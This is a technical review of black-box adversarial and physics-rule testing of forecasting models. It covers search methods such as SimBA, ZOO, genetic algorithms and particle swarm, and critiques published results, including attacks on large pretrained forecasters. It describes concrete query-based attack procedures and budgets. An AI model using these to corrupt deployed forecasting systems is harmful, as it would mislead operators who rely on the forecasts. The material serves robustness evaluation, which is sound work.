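The full HERO method as published requires white-box access because its seed ranking needs the model's gradient, although Hu and colleagues call it a black-box framework. The ARO search needs only the model's predictions.

Huang and colleagues were more careful about this. They called HDA black-box from end to end only when it doesn't use the gradient. They also offered a second measure of fragility that uses only the classifier's outputs. It measures how close an image's outputs are to those of the nearest image from another class. HERO could not use this measure unchanged because a voltage forecast has no classes.

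A tester without gradients could estimate them with two queries per reading, as *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) did for a load-forecasting model. Ranking 1,000 windows of 864 readings this way would take about 1.7 million queries, enough for about 58 full searches at HERO's budget of about 30,000 queries per seed. The tester would need far fewer queries to try ten or twenty random perturbations on each window and rank the windows by how far the predictions moved, or to choose seeds by density alone.

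### What the sensor limits allow

Once it has a seed, HERO runs the ARO search and clips each reading separately to its limits, so it can't keep related sensor readings consistent with each other. For example, drawing more current from a stack lowers its voltage, but HERO can raise both readings in the same row. Ordinary measurement noise might hide this contradiction when the changes are as small as those in the main experiment, but an engineer would notice it if they were larger.

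Clipping doesn't prevent jumps from one time step to the next either. The search alters readings after a moving-average filter has smoothed them. If the filter averages five readings and a candidate raises only one filtered value by 0.03, one raw reading would have to rise by 0.15. The next raw reading would then have to fall by 0.15 to cancel the effect, and the pattern would repeat every five steps. A small change to the model's input may therefore require a much larger and stranger disturbance at the sensor. Perturbing the raw readings before filtering them would make the test more realistic.

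The labels in the printed table of sensor ranges have probably shifted. The table gives an average stack voltage of about 27, although the text puts the initial voltage at 3.325 volts. The average current is 1,267 amperes, which would mean more than 4 kilowatts from a test bench built for 1 kilowatt. The average outlet air temperature is 3.2, which would fit the stack voltage. The range of −2.74 to 2.50 listed for the scaled stack voltage may therefore belong to another sensor. The error is harmless if it is only in the printed table, but if the program used the same labels, it clipped some sensors' readings to the ranges of others.

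Hu and colleagues acknowledge that realism depends on how accurate the limits are, and that expert knowledge may not cover all operating conditions.

### What happened to the voltage forecast

In the main example, each scaled reading could change by up to 0.03. The forecast's R² fell from 0.9951 to 0.4843, and its RMSE rose from 0.0012 to 0.0125. R² compares a model's squared error with the error from always predicting the average, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one no better than the average scores 0. The R² and RMSE imply a standard deviation of about 0.017 for the true values both before and after the attack, so the RMSE grew from 7% to 72% of that standard deviation.

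If the errors are in volts, as their size suggests, the forecast error rose from about 1 millivolt to about 12.5. The voltage-loss thresholds used to define end of life are half a percentage point apart, or about 17 millivolts, so the larger error is about three quarters of the gap between thresholds.

The attacked TSTransformer's error of 0.0125 is still well below the LSTM's error of 0.022 on unaltered data. The comparison is rough, because the example covers only part of the data, and TSTransformer's error on that part before the attack was lower than its overall figure of 0.003. But an engineer who considered only voltage error might prefer the attacked TSTransformer to the LSTM without an attack.

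The larger gap is that Hu and colleagues never report the lifetime score under attack. They motivate HERO with the dangers of wrong RUL predictions and score the unaltered models on those predictions, but they measure the damage from attacks only in voltage. The paper therefore doesn't show how far the predicted end of life moved, or whether it became later or earlier.

Their examples of dangerous errors are not very convincing. In one, the model predicted 260 hours when the true value was 261. They blame this error for delayed maintenance, but the prediction was an hour early. In another, the model predicted 336 hours instead of 261, which would cause a delay.

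The R² result also comes from a single example, which shows that the model can fail badly under small changes but not how often it does. Hu and colleagues don't report an average over many seeds or the share of seeds on which the error exceeded a tolerance, even though their definition of an adversarial example requires a tolerance.

### The comparison with HDA

Hu and colleagues ran only one other method, HDA. It searches with a genetic algorithm (GA) that has two fitness functions. While the classifier still labels most of the population correctly, the GA ranks candidates only by how close they are to fooling it. Once most of them fool it, the GA adds a second term that rewards images close to the original. If too many then stop fooling the classifier, the GA returns to the first fitness function.

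Huang and colleagues introduced the switch because a single weighted sum could fail. When they gave similarity a large weight, an ordinary GA ended with no successful candidates, while about 60% of the two-step population still succeeded. HERO returned to the single weighted sum, so it can fail in the same way if the weight is badly chosen.

Huang and colleagues compared HDA with PGD, a white-box attack that, like BIM, takes repeated gradient steps. The table shows results for handwritten digits, the hardest of the five datasets for both methods.

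| Method | Success on random seeds | Success on ranked seeds |
|---|---|---|
| HDA's genetic algorithm | 20.8% | 67.6% |
| PGD | 42.2% | 78.5% |

Choosing better seeds helped the GA more than switching to gradients would have. This is the best evidence for HERO's idea of ranking seeds, although it comes from the gradient-free ranking, which HERO can't use. On small colour photographs, PGD and HDA both succeeded on every seed, but PGD took about 10 seconds and HDA about 12 minutes. PGD also fooled the classifiers by a wider margin, while HDA's images stayed closer to the originals.

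For the fuel cell, Hu and colleagues plotted results for 80 randomly selected samples. HERO's perturbations were smaller than HDA's yet caused larger prediction errors. The results appear only in a chart, without averages or a statistical test.

It is also unclear how HDA was adapted for this test. The original switches fitness functions when most candidates change the predicted class, but a voltage forecast has no class. The adapted version must either use a tolerance instead or omit the switch, and the paper doesn't say which. HERO and HDA also differ in their autoencoders, fitness functions, sensor limits and optimisers, so the comparison can't show that ARO caused the difference in results. Running HERO with ARO and again with a GA, keeping everything else the same, would have tested this.

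### The timing result

Hu and colleagues also timed the two methods with 300 initial candidates and 100 rounds. HERO was faster, and its lead grew as they asked for more test samples. Any fixed difference in time per sample would make the lead grow, though they present the growth as a sign of efficiency. If one method takes 20 seconds per sample and the other 30, the gap is 10 seconds after one sample and 1,000 seconds after a hundred, but the ratio between their times stays the same.

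They attribute the time difference to ARO's lower operation count. But this doesn't change the number of queries, so it can't explain a large difference if querying the model takes most of the time.

Huang and colleagues' published algorithm for HDA suggests another explanation. It keeps the parents in the population alongside the new children, then scores them all at the start of the next round. A program that doesn't store the parents' scores will query the model again for windows it has already tested. Storing them would avoid these repeat queries without changing the optimiser. Counting each method's queries would show whether this happened, but Hu and colleagues report only time.

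HDA also had a smaller search budget than in the image tests, where it used 1,000 candidates and up to 500 rounds, or about 500,000 evaluations per seed. Three hundred candidates over 100 rounds is 6% of that. If the 80-sample comparison also used 300 candidates and 100 rounds, HDA may have stopped well before it had finished improving.

### Changing a single reading

*Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting*, published in 2023, introduced nVITA, a search that uses differential evolution (DE) to change only n values in a window. It resembles the one-pixel attack on images. Each change is defined by its time step, sensor and size, so with n = 1 a candidate has three variables however large the window is.

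In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran nVITA with n = 1 on four public datasets and three types of network. They tested 150 windows from each dataset, using 15 candidates and up to 60 rounds, or roughly 900 queries, per window. The table gives the results for one network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), with changes of up to 20% of the data's average range. An error of 1 is as bad as always predicting the average.

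| Dataset | No attack | nVITA, one reading changed | FGSM, every reading changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity use | 0.541 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
| New Zealand temperatures | 0.318 | 0.419 | 1.015 |
| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| Oil price | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.068 |

On electricity use, altering one reading did more than half as much damage as FGSM did by altering them all. On the two financial series, it did almost none. We can't tell from these columns which search method is better, because FGSM could change much more of the window. But the effect of a single bad reading varies widely between datasets, which matters where isolated sensor glitches are a concern. A change of 20% of the range, though, would often be an obvious spike.

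nVITA took between 3.5 and 16 seconds per window on average. BIM took about 2 seconds for 200 gradient steps, and FGSM about 0.004.

Xiao and colleagues trained a small network to imitate nVITA so that they could alter new windows without querying the forecaster. The network learned which reading to change, and by how much, from 100 windows that nVITA had already altered. Its attacks on electricity-use forecasts were usually weaker than nVITA's. For the GRU in the table, the network raised the error to 0.620, compared with nVITA's 0.883. On the exchange-rate and oil datasets, it picked the same reading as nVITA no more than 20% of the time.

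In some tests the copy raised prediction error more than nVITA did. With a limit of 5% on New Zealand temperatures, the copy raised an LSTM's error from 0.322 to 0.386, while nVITA raised it only to 0.354. The copy was trained on nVITA's outputs, so it should not beat nVITA if those outputs were the best available. Either the DE search often missed the best single change, or the copy sometimes exceeded the limit, since Xiao and colleagues describe no step that clips its output. The first explanation would mean that 900 queries were too few even for a three-variable search.

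### Searching with 200 queries

*TSFAdv*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, works with a much smaller budget. It uses natural evolution strategies, which sample a group of candidates around one point, use their scores to estimate a gradient, and move the point. Unlike a GA or PSO, this method discards the candidates after each round and keeps only the point. The perturbations change the strength and timing of waves at different frequencies, and the search favours the frequencies to which forecasters are most sensitive.

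The researchers attacked seven types of forecasting network with 200 queries per attack. They measured damage to the whole forecast curve instead of averaging the error at each step. One measure, dynamic time warping, stretches the time axis to align two curves as closely as possible before comparing them, so it penalizes a correct but slightly late forecast only a little. The other is based on whether the curve slopes the wrong way. The median gains were 39% on the first measure and 26% on the second. For an operator who schedules equipment around the daily peak in demand, a forecast that slopes the wrong way may do more harm than one slightly too high all day.

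## Testing predictions against physical rules

The tests described so far count a prediction as a failure when it moves too far from a reference value, but a changed prediction is not always an error. If an engine really starts to run hotter, it may have less time left, and a good model should lower its estimate. These tests would count a large but correct drop as a failure.

### When a prediction should change

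The strength of the objection depends on why the reading changed. Suppose a model predicts that a jet engine has a remaining useful life (RUL) of 112 cycles, then predicts only 90 cycles when the temperature at the compressor outlet rises by 2%.

If the temperature sensor has drifted but the engine hasn't changed, the engine's true remaining life hasn't changed either. The 22-cycle shift in the prediction is then an error caused by the bad reading alone.

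The objection holds if the engine really is hotter. Its remaining life may have fallen by 5 cycles or by 30, and the tester has no recorded outcome for an engine in that state. Measuring the prediction's error from the true value doesn't help, because that value applies to the engine before it got hotter.

If the search raises a fuel cell's current without raising its current density to match, the readings are physically impossible, so there is no true lifetime to compare with the prediction. A large change in the prediction then shows that the monitor accepts bad data, which a simple input check could fix, but not that it misjudges real fuel cells.

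A drifting sensor and a hot engine can produce the same window of readings. No model can give the right answer for both, so the tester has to decide in advance which cause the test represents. Other sensors sometimes help tell the two apart, since a real rise in temperature usually affects their readings too.

### Invariance and directional tests

Engineers often know whether an output should rise or fall when an input changes, even if they don't know by how much. Working with the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier, Ben Braiek and colleagues wrote this knowledge down as rules, then searched for inputs that made a model's predictions break them.

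Physical rules lead to two kinds of test. An invariance test changes the inputs in a way that should leave the output roughly the same, while a directional test changes them in a way that should raise or lower it. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both to CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language models. Software engineers call the general approach metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know the correct output for a single input but do know how two outputs should be related.

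The fitness function measures how far the model breaks the rule. If x is the original input and z is the altered one, the deviation is:

- f(x) − f(z) if the output should rise
- |f(x) − f(z)| if the output should stay the same
- f(z) − f(x) if the output should fall

The altered input violates the rule if the deviation exceeds a tolerance that allows for sensor noise. The middle case is the ordinary adversarial test, which looks for a large movement in either direction. It therefore suits sensor faults, and the directional cases suit real changes in operating conditions.

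One of the aircraft rules is that in steady flight, if airspeed rises while the weight, slats and flaps stay the same, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) should fall. The wing's lift must roughly equal the aircraft's weight. A wing produces lift by deflecting air downwards, and at higher speed it can produce the same lift at a smaller angle.

Suppose a model predicts 6.0° at 200 knots, and the tolerance is 0.2°. The search raises the airspeed to 210 knots. The table shows four possible predictions.

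| Prediction at 210 knots | Deviation, f(z) − f(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6.40° | 0.40° | Violation |
| 6.10° | 0.10° | Pass, within the tolerance |
| 5.99° | −0.01° | Pass |
| 5.44° | −0.56° | Pass |

Lift grows with the square of airspeed and roughly in proportion to the angle of attack, so the last prediction is about right. The test can't distinguish it from a prediction of 5.99°, which hardly accounts for the extra speed. A model whose prediction never changes would also pass every test here. To catch these models, a tester can require the prediction to change by a minimum amount. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, if the air is 3 °C warmer, the predicted runoff from a river catchment must fall by at least a tenth of the increase in potential evaporation.

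### How far the search may go

Directional rules allow large changes as well as small ones. For a rule about higher airspeed, Ben Braiek and colleagues let the search choose any value from the recorded airspeed up to the top of the expected range. They also exclude conditions outside the aircraft's flight envelope, such as an airspeed too high for the altitude.

Inputs that a rule doesn't mention should stay within a small tolerance of their recorded values, but the printed formula for their limits is wrong. It gives the range from min(m, x − tol) to max(M, x + tol), where m and M are the lowest and highest expected values. For an airspeed of 200 knots, a tolerance of 2 and an expected range of 120 to 350, this allows anything from 120 to 350 instead of 198 to 202. The min and max are probably swapped. The software probably used the intended limits, because one of the two aircraft models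 did well on the invariance tests. Under the printed formula, those tests would have allowed large changes in airspeed, and almost any sensible model would have failed them.

### What the searches found

Ben Braiek and colleagues tested two small neural networks. One predicts the angle of attack from airspeed, weight, slat setting and flap angle, and the team had 1,338 flight points for it. The other takes eight inputs and predicts the temperature at two sensors on the wing's leading edge, to check that the anti-icing system keeps the wing warm enough. The team had only 90 points for this network, because pilots had to hold steady conditions for up to tens of minutes to record each one.

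Each point is a single row of values that summarises a period of steady flight. The engineers extracted the points from flight time series, but the values in a row have no order in time, so a point is not an input window. The study therefore tests physical rules and compares optimisers, but it does not test a forecaster.

The team used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and trains a network ten times, each time holding back a different part. They compared a genetic algorithm (GA) and particle swarm optimisation (PSO) with random sampling, using the same number of generated inputs for each method. The table shows the results on training data with 361,000 generated inputs. A valid input is one that the aircraft could encounter in flight.

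| Network | Method | Unique violations | Valid inputs | Duplicates among violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random sampling | 1,302 | 31% | 0% |
| Angle of attack | PSO | 9,340 | 44% | 32% |
| Angle of attack | GA | 920 | 28% | 10% |
| Anti-icing | Random sampling | 29.5 | 90% | 0% |
| Anti-icing | PSO | 1,100 | 99% | 82% |
| Anti-icing | GA | 17 | 82% | 35% |

PSO found about 7 times as many violations as random sampling on the angle-of-attack network and 37 times as many on the anti-icing network. The GA did worse than random sampling in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both networks, training and held-out data, and two budgets. In the eighth, the GA found 12.1 violations and random sampling found 9.4.

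Ben Braiek and colleagues point out that the methods that generated more valid inputs also found more violations, and they argue that a search that stays in valid regions has more chances to find a failure. But on the anti-icing network, PSO generated only 1.1 times as many valid inputs as random sampling and found 37 times as many violations, so most of its advantage must come from following the fitness scores.

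The explanation fits the GA better. Adjusted for invalid inputs and duplicates, its violation rate was about 90% of random sampling's on the angle-of-attack network and 97% on the anti-icing network, so selection and crossover seem to have given it almost no useful guidance. The budget for the angle-of-attack network was about 100 candidates for each rule and flight point, enough for only a few rounds of evolution. But the same total, spread over far fewer anti-icing points, allowed about 15 times as many candidates per point, and the GA still did worse than random sampling.

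The team attributes PSO's duplicates to too much exploitation, with the swarm returning to solutions it had already found. They count two inputs as duplicates only if every value is identical. Real-valued inputs are unlikely to match exactly by chance, but clipping values at the limits could produce duplicates by moving many candidates to the same corner of the search region.

This strict definition also inflates the count of unique violations. Two inputs that differ by a thousandth of a knot count as two failures, although an engineer would investigate them as one. The paper doesn't report how many flight points had at least one violation, so PSO's lead in distinct problems could be much smaller than its lead in raw counts. It also doesn't report how large the violations were or give the numerical tolerances, and the tolerances affect every count.

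The angle-of-attack network passed most invariance tests, and its violations were split about evenly between rules for rising and falling outputs. The anti-icing network failed many invariance tests, which the team attributes to its small dataset. It also broke the rules for falling temperatures more often than those for rising ones. Most of its training flights had warm wings, so the searches for colder wings tested it in conditions that were rare in its training data.

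### Retraining and the engineers' comments

The usual way to retrain on adversarial examples is to add each altered input to the training data with its original answer. This would be wrong for a directional rule, because the right answer has changed by an unknown amount. Ben Braiek and colleagues instead added a penalty for breaking the rule:

penalty = max(0, deviation − tolerance)²

In the airspeed example, a deviation of 0.40° has a penalty of 0.04, and any deviation up to 0.20° has none. The team automatically scaled the penalty to about the size of the ordinary prediction error so that neither would dominate. Their printed pseudocode applies this scaling to the ordinary error a second time and leaves the penalty out of the total. This must be a mistake, because a network trained that way would learn nothing from the violations.

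After retraining, the team rechecked the violations they had found near the held-out flight points. Between 78% and 85% had disappeared for the angle-of-attack network, and over 99% for the anti-icing network. The retraining did not use these flights, so the improvement generalized beyond the flights used for retraining. However, the team did not run a new search, which might have found other violations.

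Retraining had a mixed effect on ordinary accuracy. The table gives the root mean square error on held-out flights before retraining and after retraining on the violations from each search.

| Output | Before | Random sampling | PSO | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 0.498° | 0.497° | 0.996° | 0.444° |
| Wing temperature, sensor A | 4.09 °C | 4.73 °C | 4.42 °C | 3.98 °C |
| Wing temperature, sensor B | 7.52 °C | 7.92 °C | 6.83 °C | 7.16 °C |

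Retraining on PSO's violations doubled the error in the angle of attack, while retraining on the GA's much smaller set improved all three outputs. Ben Braiek and colleagues conclude that the GA found few but useful examples. They may be right, but each round of cross-validation held out only nine anti-icing flights, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied. Some of the smaller differences could therefore be chance, though the doubling is harder to explain that way. PSO supplied about 14 times as many violations as the GA for that network, and the team suggests that such a high density of violations can harm accuracy.

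The team also interviewed two senior Bombardier engineers, one who works on aircraft performance and one on thermodynamics. The engineers saw the search as a large-scale version of the "what if" questions they already ask of their models, such as what happens to the output if one input rises by 1%. They doubted it would be easy to define where the rules apply in more complicated systems. The search can make large changes to several inputs at once, and these can have combined effects that a simple rule ignores.

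The team added the tolerance because an earlier version without one reported many violations in which the output had moved only very slightly the wrong way, and retraining made the network follow the theory too strictly on noisy flight data. The engineers also asked for a way to balance consistency against accuracy, so the team added a weight for this. Their industrial partners considered a network with an average error of 1° that follows the rules more useful for some work than one with an average error of 0.5° that often breaks them.

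### Rules for readings in order

When a model takes an input window, a tester who raises the airspeed also has to specify which time steps to change, how quickly the airspeed rises, and when the prediction should change.

*Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) includes a rule over lags, the delays between a cause and its effects. Extra heating at any time step must raise the predicted room temperature at every later step. A tester can apply the deviation formula to each step of the forecast and use the largest deviation as the fitness. Suppose extra heating changes three successive predictions by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4 °C. The largest deviation is 0.4 °C, a clear violation at the third step. Summing the changes would hide this violation because the total is +0.1 °C. Rules can also cover the time before the cause. Li and colleagues require that a storm leave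 the forecast unchanged for all times before it arrives.

The changes must be physically possible from one time step to the next. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses PSO to alter a vehicle's recorded path. The method limits the vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration, based on the averages and spreads in real data. If a candidate breaks a limit, the method shrinks the perturbation. It also includes three unaltered points on either side of the altered section so that the joins look natural. An engine tester could similarly limit how fast each temperature or pressure changes.

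*DTP-Attack* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, argues that PSO is a poor choice for realistic paths because its inventors designed it for problems without constraints. PSO produced more valid inputs than either alternative in the aircraft study, but those constraints involved a handful of values, whereas every step in a path or sensor record limits the next. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by altering the vehicle's controls and calculating the path from them. The equivalent for an engine would be to alter the throttle or the wear in a simulator and use the readings it generates.

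Some rules compare successive predictions. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) notes that irreversible damage, such as a growing crack, should move a health indicator in only one direction. For an unrepaired engine, the RUL predicted at cycle 110 should therefore be no higher than at cycle 100. But a good model may raise its estimate when new readings show that its earlier estimate was too low, so this rule needs a wide tolerance.

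A tester can write more complicated rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. One such rule is "if the temperature stays high for ten steps, the predicted RUL must fall within the next five". *GradSTL* (2025) explains that evaluating a rule gives a number that roughly measures how much the signal would have to change to switch between obeying and breaking it. A population search could use that number as its fitness.

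### Accurate forecasters that respond the wrong way

Several recent studies have run directional tests on models that take sequences as input. The studies applied fixed changes to the inputs instead of searching for changes, and still found serious failures in models with good ordinary accuracy.

*Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested an LSTM that predicts river flow by raising every input temperature by 1 °C. In warm, low-lying areas this should reduce the flow, because more water evaporates, but the LSTM often predicted more flow, especially during floods. A version trained only on low-lying river basins mostly predicted less, as expected. Both versions fitted the recorded flows very well, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

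Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, found a likely cause for a similar failure in models that forecast blood glucose. They changed the background insulin supply of simulated patients and compared glucose four hours later with the forecasts. Six of seven models predicted the right direction in fewer than 10% of cases, and the design of the seventh prevented it from responding to insulin. The training data came from a simulated automatic pump that delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Higher insulin doses in those records are therefore followed by higher glucose, and the models seem to have learned that pattern instead of learning that insulin lowers glucose.

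*PMB-NN* (Zhang, Que and Wang, 2026) tested forecasting models on three-hour windows from 25 people with diabetes. The test added a dose of insulin when glucose was high and updated the input that tracks active insulin to match. An LSTM gave the expected response, a glucose forecast that fell or stayed the same, in a median of 1% of windows. In nearly all the others, it predicted that the extra insulin would raise glucose.

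A violation can also come from a bad rule. Reichert and colleagues stress that expert expectations may be wrong, and their own rule for warming depends on the place and season. In snowy mountains, warming melts the snow sooner, which raises river flow early in the year and lowers it later, so a correct model would violate a rule that ignored place and season.

Li and colleagues guard against bad rules by trying each test on simple simulators before using it. Simulators with correct physics must pass, and ones with a deliberate fault must fail. This also helps to set the tolerance, which must be loose enough to pass the correct simulators and tight enough to catch the faulty ones.

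Li and colleagues tested an LSTM for flood forecasting, and it failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. In one, adding a storm lowered the predicted runoff on a later day. But the tests used an invented catchment with invented weather, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model has broken a physical law or is just far from its training data. Starting from recorded windows and changing them only modestly reduces this problem.

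Search is more useful for finding rare failures than failures that occur in most windows, which a tester can find almost without it. On the anti-icing network, random sampling took about 12,000 generated inputs to find each unique violation, while PSO took about 330.

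## Population search compared with cheaper black-box methods

A search with 300 candidates and 100 rounds uses about 30,000 queries per seed. To judge whether a population is worth that many queries, a tester needs to know what simpler methods would find with the same number. The wind-speed and fuel-cell studies did not test any of the methods below, so most of the evidence comes from other forecasting models and from classifiers.

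### Random sampling

Random sampling draws candidates from the permitted region without using earlier results to guide later draws. It queries the model once for each candidate and keeps the best.

This is a bigger handicap in large windows. In the earlier example, where a prediction rises by one unit for each of 864 readings raised to its limit, the best of 30,000 random candidates would raise the prediction by about 70 units, or 8% of the possible 864. With only four readings, the best of 30,000 would usually achieve more than 90% of the maximum rise. Random sampling is therefore competitive with population search when there are few variables. On the aircraft networks, which had four to eight inputs, it usually beat the GA, although PSO easily beat it.

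Liu and colleagues attacked forecasters based on large language models and found that their method, which estimates gradients from queries, did far more damage than random noise of similar size. But that noise was added without any feedback from the model, which makes it a weaker baseline than the best of many random candidates.

### Estimating the gradient with ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated gradients from queries alone. For each reading, the tester raises the value by a tiny amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by the same amount and queries again:

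slope for reading i ≈ [g(δ + h·eᵢ) − g(δ − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here g is the fitness, and eᵢ is a window with 1 at reading i and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the fitness is the predicted RUL, h is 0.0001, and the two predictions are 112.003 and 111.997 cycles. The slope is then 30, so raising that reading by 0.01 should add about 0.3 cycles to the prediction. The tester moves the readings in the direction that raises the fitness, then estimates the slopes again.

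A central-difference estimate of the gradient needs two queries per input value. One of the image classifiers that Chen and colleagues attacked takes 268,203 input values, so a complete gradient would need 536,406 queries. They avoided this by updating a random batch of 128 values at a time. For large images, they also started with a coarse perturbation, refined it later, and concentrated on the regions that had already changed most.

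Population search was attractive for images because estimating a gradient took a huge number of queries. Time-series input windows are much smaller than images, so this reason mostly disappears. A complete gradient for 864 readings takes 1,728 queries, so a budget of 30,000 queries would be enough for a 17-step version of BIM. A black-box version of FGSM would use only about 6% of that budget, because it needs only the signs of a single gradient.

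The best-known result in favour of populations is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a comparison with a slow method. Alzantot and colleagues found that their GA needed thousands of times fewer queries than ZOO on small images. On the same set of images, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, needed an average of 322 queries for an attack with no population, and they quote an average of 259 for AutoZOOM, a faster descendant of ZOO. *They Might NOT Be Giants* (2019) reports that PSO matched or beat the GA with fewer queries, but both of those methods use populations.

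Finite differences can fail when monitoring software rounds its output. If a supplier's interface rounds RUL to whole cycles, predictions of 112.003 and 111.997 both come back as 112, and the estimated slope is zero. The tester then needs a much larger h, which makes the estimate less accurate. Population search makes larger changes to the input from the start, so rounding affects it less.

### One direction at a time with SimBA

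The attack by Guo and colleagues, SimBA, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It works as follows:

1. Pick a direction at random from a fixed set, without reusing any.
2. Add a step in that direction and query the model. Keep the change if the fitness improves.
3. If it doesn't, subtract the step instead, query again and keep that change if it helps.
4. If neither helps, leave the window as it was and go on to the next direction.

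SimBA uses one or two queries per direction, and averaged 1.4 to 1.5 on images. In the 864-reading example, raising a reading always helps, so SimBA would raise every reading by its full permitted amount in 865 queries, one for the seed and one for each reading. Trying 30,000 random candidates would get only 8% of the way.

The directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so no step can cancel another. The tester therefore knows before starting that, after T steps of size s, the Euclidean size of the perturbation will be at most s√T. For example, a hundred steps of 0.01 give at most 0.1.

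Each direction can be a change to a single reading (point-wise), a cosine wave or a wavelet. Guo and colleagues found that slow cosine waves cut the median number of queries from 944 to 582 on large images but did not help on small ones. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class on large images, the cosine version failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the point-wise version succeeded on all.

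Zhang and colleagues found that wavelets were the most effective attack on forecasting models, followed by point-wise changes and then cosine waves. This may be because these models are often most sensitive to the latest readings. A wavelet can concentrate its change there, while a cosine wave spreads much of its change over older readings.

SimBA can miss failures that need several changes at once. Suppose a rise in temperature or pressure alone doesn't affect a monitor's prediction, but a rise in both does. SimBA tests each change separately, rejects both and doesn't try them again. A population may contain a candidate with both changes by chance, and selection will then keep it. This kind of interaction is the best argument for using a population. A practical advantage is that a population can submit a whole round of queries at once, while SimBA needs the result of each query before choosing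 the next. ZOO can also submit all the queries for one gradient at once.

A tester can also choose which time steps to change without running a population search. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues split the window into regions, change each one slightly, keep those that affect the output most, and split these again until they reach single time steps. On a dataset with 315 time steps and three variables, their attack succeeded in 57.5% of cases on average, compared with 27.5% when they picked the positions at random.

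### Transfer from a surrogate

A surrogate attack runs most of its computation on a substitute model instead of the target. Once the tester has trained the substitute, checking each finished perturbation takes only one query to the target.

Attacking through a surrogate model suits targets that limit queries, but the perturbations may not transfer to the target. When Ding and colleagues attacked five time-series classifiers, the surrogate method succeeded in 10.9% of cases on average, compared with 52.3% for AutoZOOM. Its success rate was 33% against a convolutional network and below 7% against each of the other four. They attribute the low average to the variety of network designs, which makes it hard for one surrogate to imitate them all.

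Transfer between forecasters also depends on their architecture. Xiao and colleagues, who trained a small network to imitate a DE search, found that attacks learned from a GRU or LSTM worked similarly well on the other, while attacks learned from a convolutional network were weaker on both. In the early jet-engine results, by contrast, perturbations lost little effectiveness when transferred from a convolutional network to a GRU. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* uses momentum to improve transfer. Averaging gradients over several steps makes the attack less likely to exploit a weakness found only in the surrogate.

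Surrogates also require queries up front. Xiao and colleagues trained their imitator on 100 windows at roughly 900 queries each, or 90,000 in all. That averages 90 queries per window if the tester then attacks 1,000 new windows, but 9,000 if the tester attacks only ten.

### Large forecasting models tested without a population

Zhang and colleagues ran the fullest black-box test of forecasters. They attacked six large pretrained models on eight datasets covering electricity, solar power, transport, weather, cloud computing, births and sales. Each window held 128 readings of one series. The attacks could change the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the window. The maximum change ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the window's variance.

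For comparison, they ran 300 steps of the white-box attack PGD. The table averages their results over the eight datasets and gives the increase in error as a multiple of the model's ordinary error, so 1.0 means the error doubled.

| Forecaster | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 |
| TimeMoE | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| UniTS | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Moirai | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chronos | Not run | 0.4 |
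| TabPFN-TS | Not run | 1.4 |

SimBA more than doubled the errors of TimesFM and TabPFN-TS, so a black-box test can find serious failures in forecasters without using population search. It also worked on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which PGD could not attack because they sort numerical values into bins, leaving no usable gradient.

TimeMoE looks like the most robust of the first four models under PGD, but SimBA did more damage to it than PGD did on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that routes inputs between subnetworks disrupts the gradient. An owner who has the weights and runs only a gradient attack could therefore greatly overestimate the model's robustness. The two attacks also gave different results for model size. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but there was no clear pattern under SimBA.

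ZOO came last of the three methods, but it had only 500 queries, too few to estimate two complete gradients for 128 readings. Even two updates, with steps of 0.05, could move a reading by at most 0.1, while the limit in that comparison was 0.5 for a series with a variance of 1. The main text of the paper gives a one-sided difference, which needs fewer queries and would allow nearly four updates, but these could still move a reading by at most 0.2. PGD had 300 steps and could easily reach the limit. ZOO's poor result may therefore be due more to the small number of queries than to the method.

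Zhang and colleagues did not run a GA, PSO or any other population search, and they did not report how many queries SimBA used. Their study can't show whether a population search would have found worse failures than SimBA did.

### Seven optimisers on image classifiers

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared population methods on a larger scale. They ran a GA, four versions of DE (basic, JADE, SADE and SHADE), grey wolf optimisation and INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages. Each optimiser had 500 candidates and ran for up to 500 rounds, for a maximum of about 250,000 queries. All of them used a software library's default settings.

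The fitness function rewards a low probability for the right class and subtracts α times a penalty for perturbation size. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which each optimiser succeeded when it could change every colour value by up to 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Optimiser | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 57 | 97 | 92 | 75 | 64 |
| DE | 60 | 74 | 74 | 73 | 74 |
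| JADE | 55 | 82 | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| SADE | 56 | 66 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| SHADE | 56 | 90 | 77 | 73 | 71 |
| Grey wolf | 10 | 62 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| INFO | 53 | 53 | 55 | 55 | 52 |

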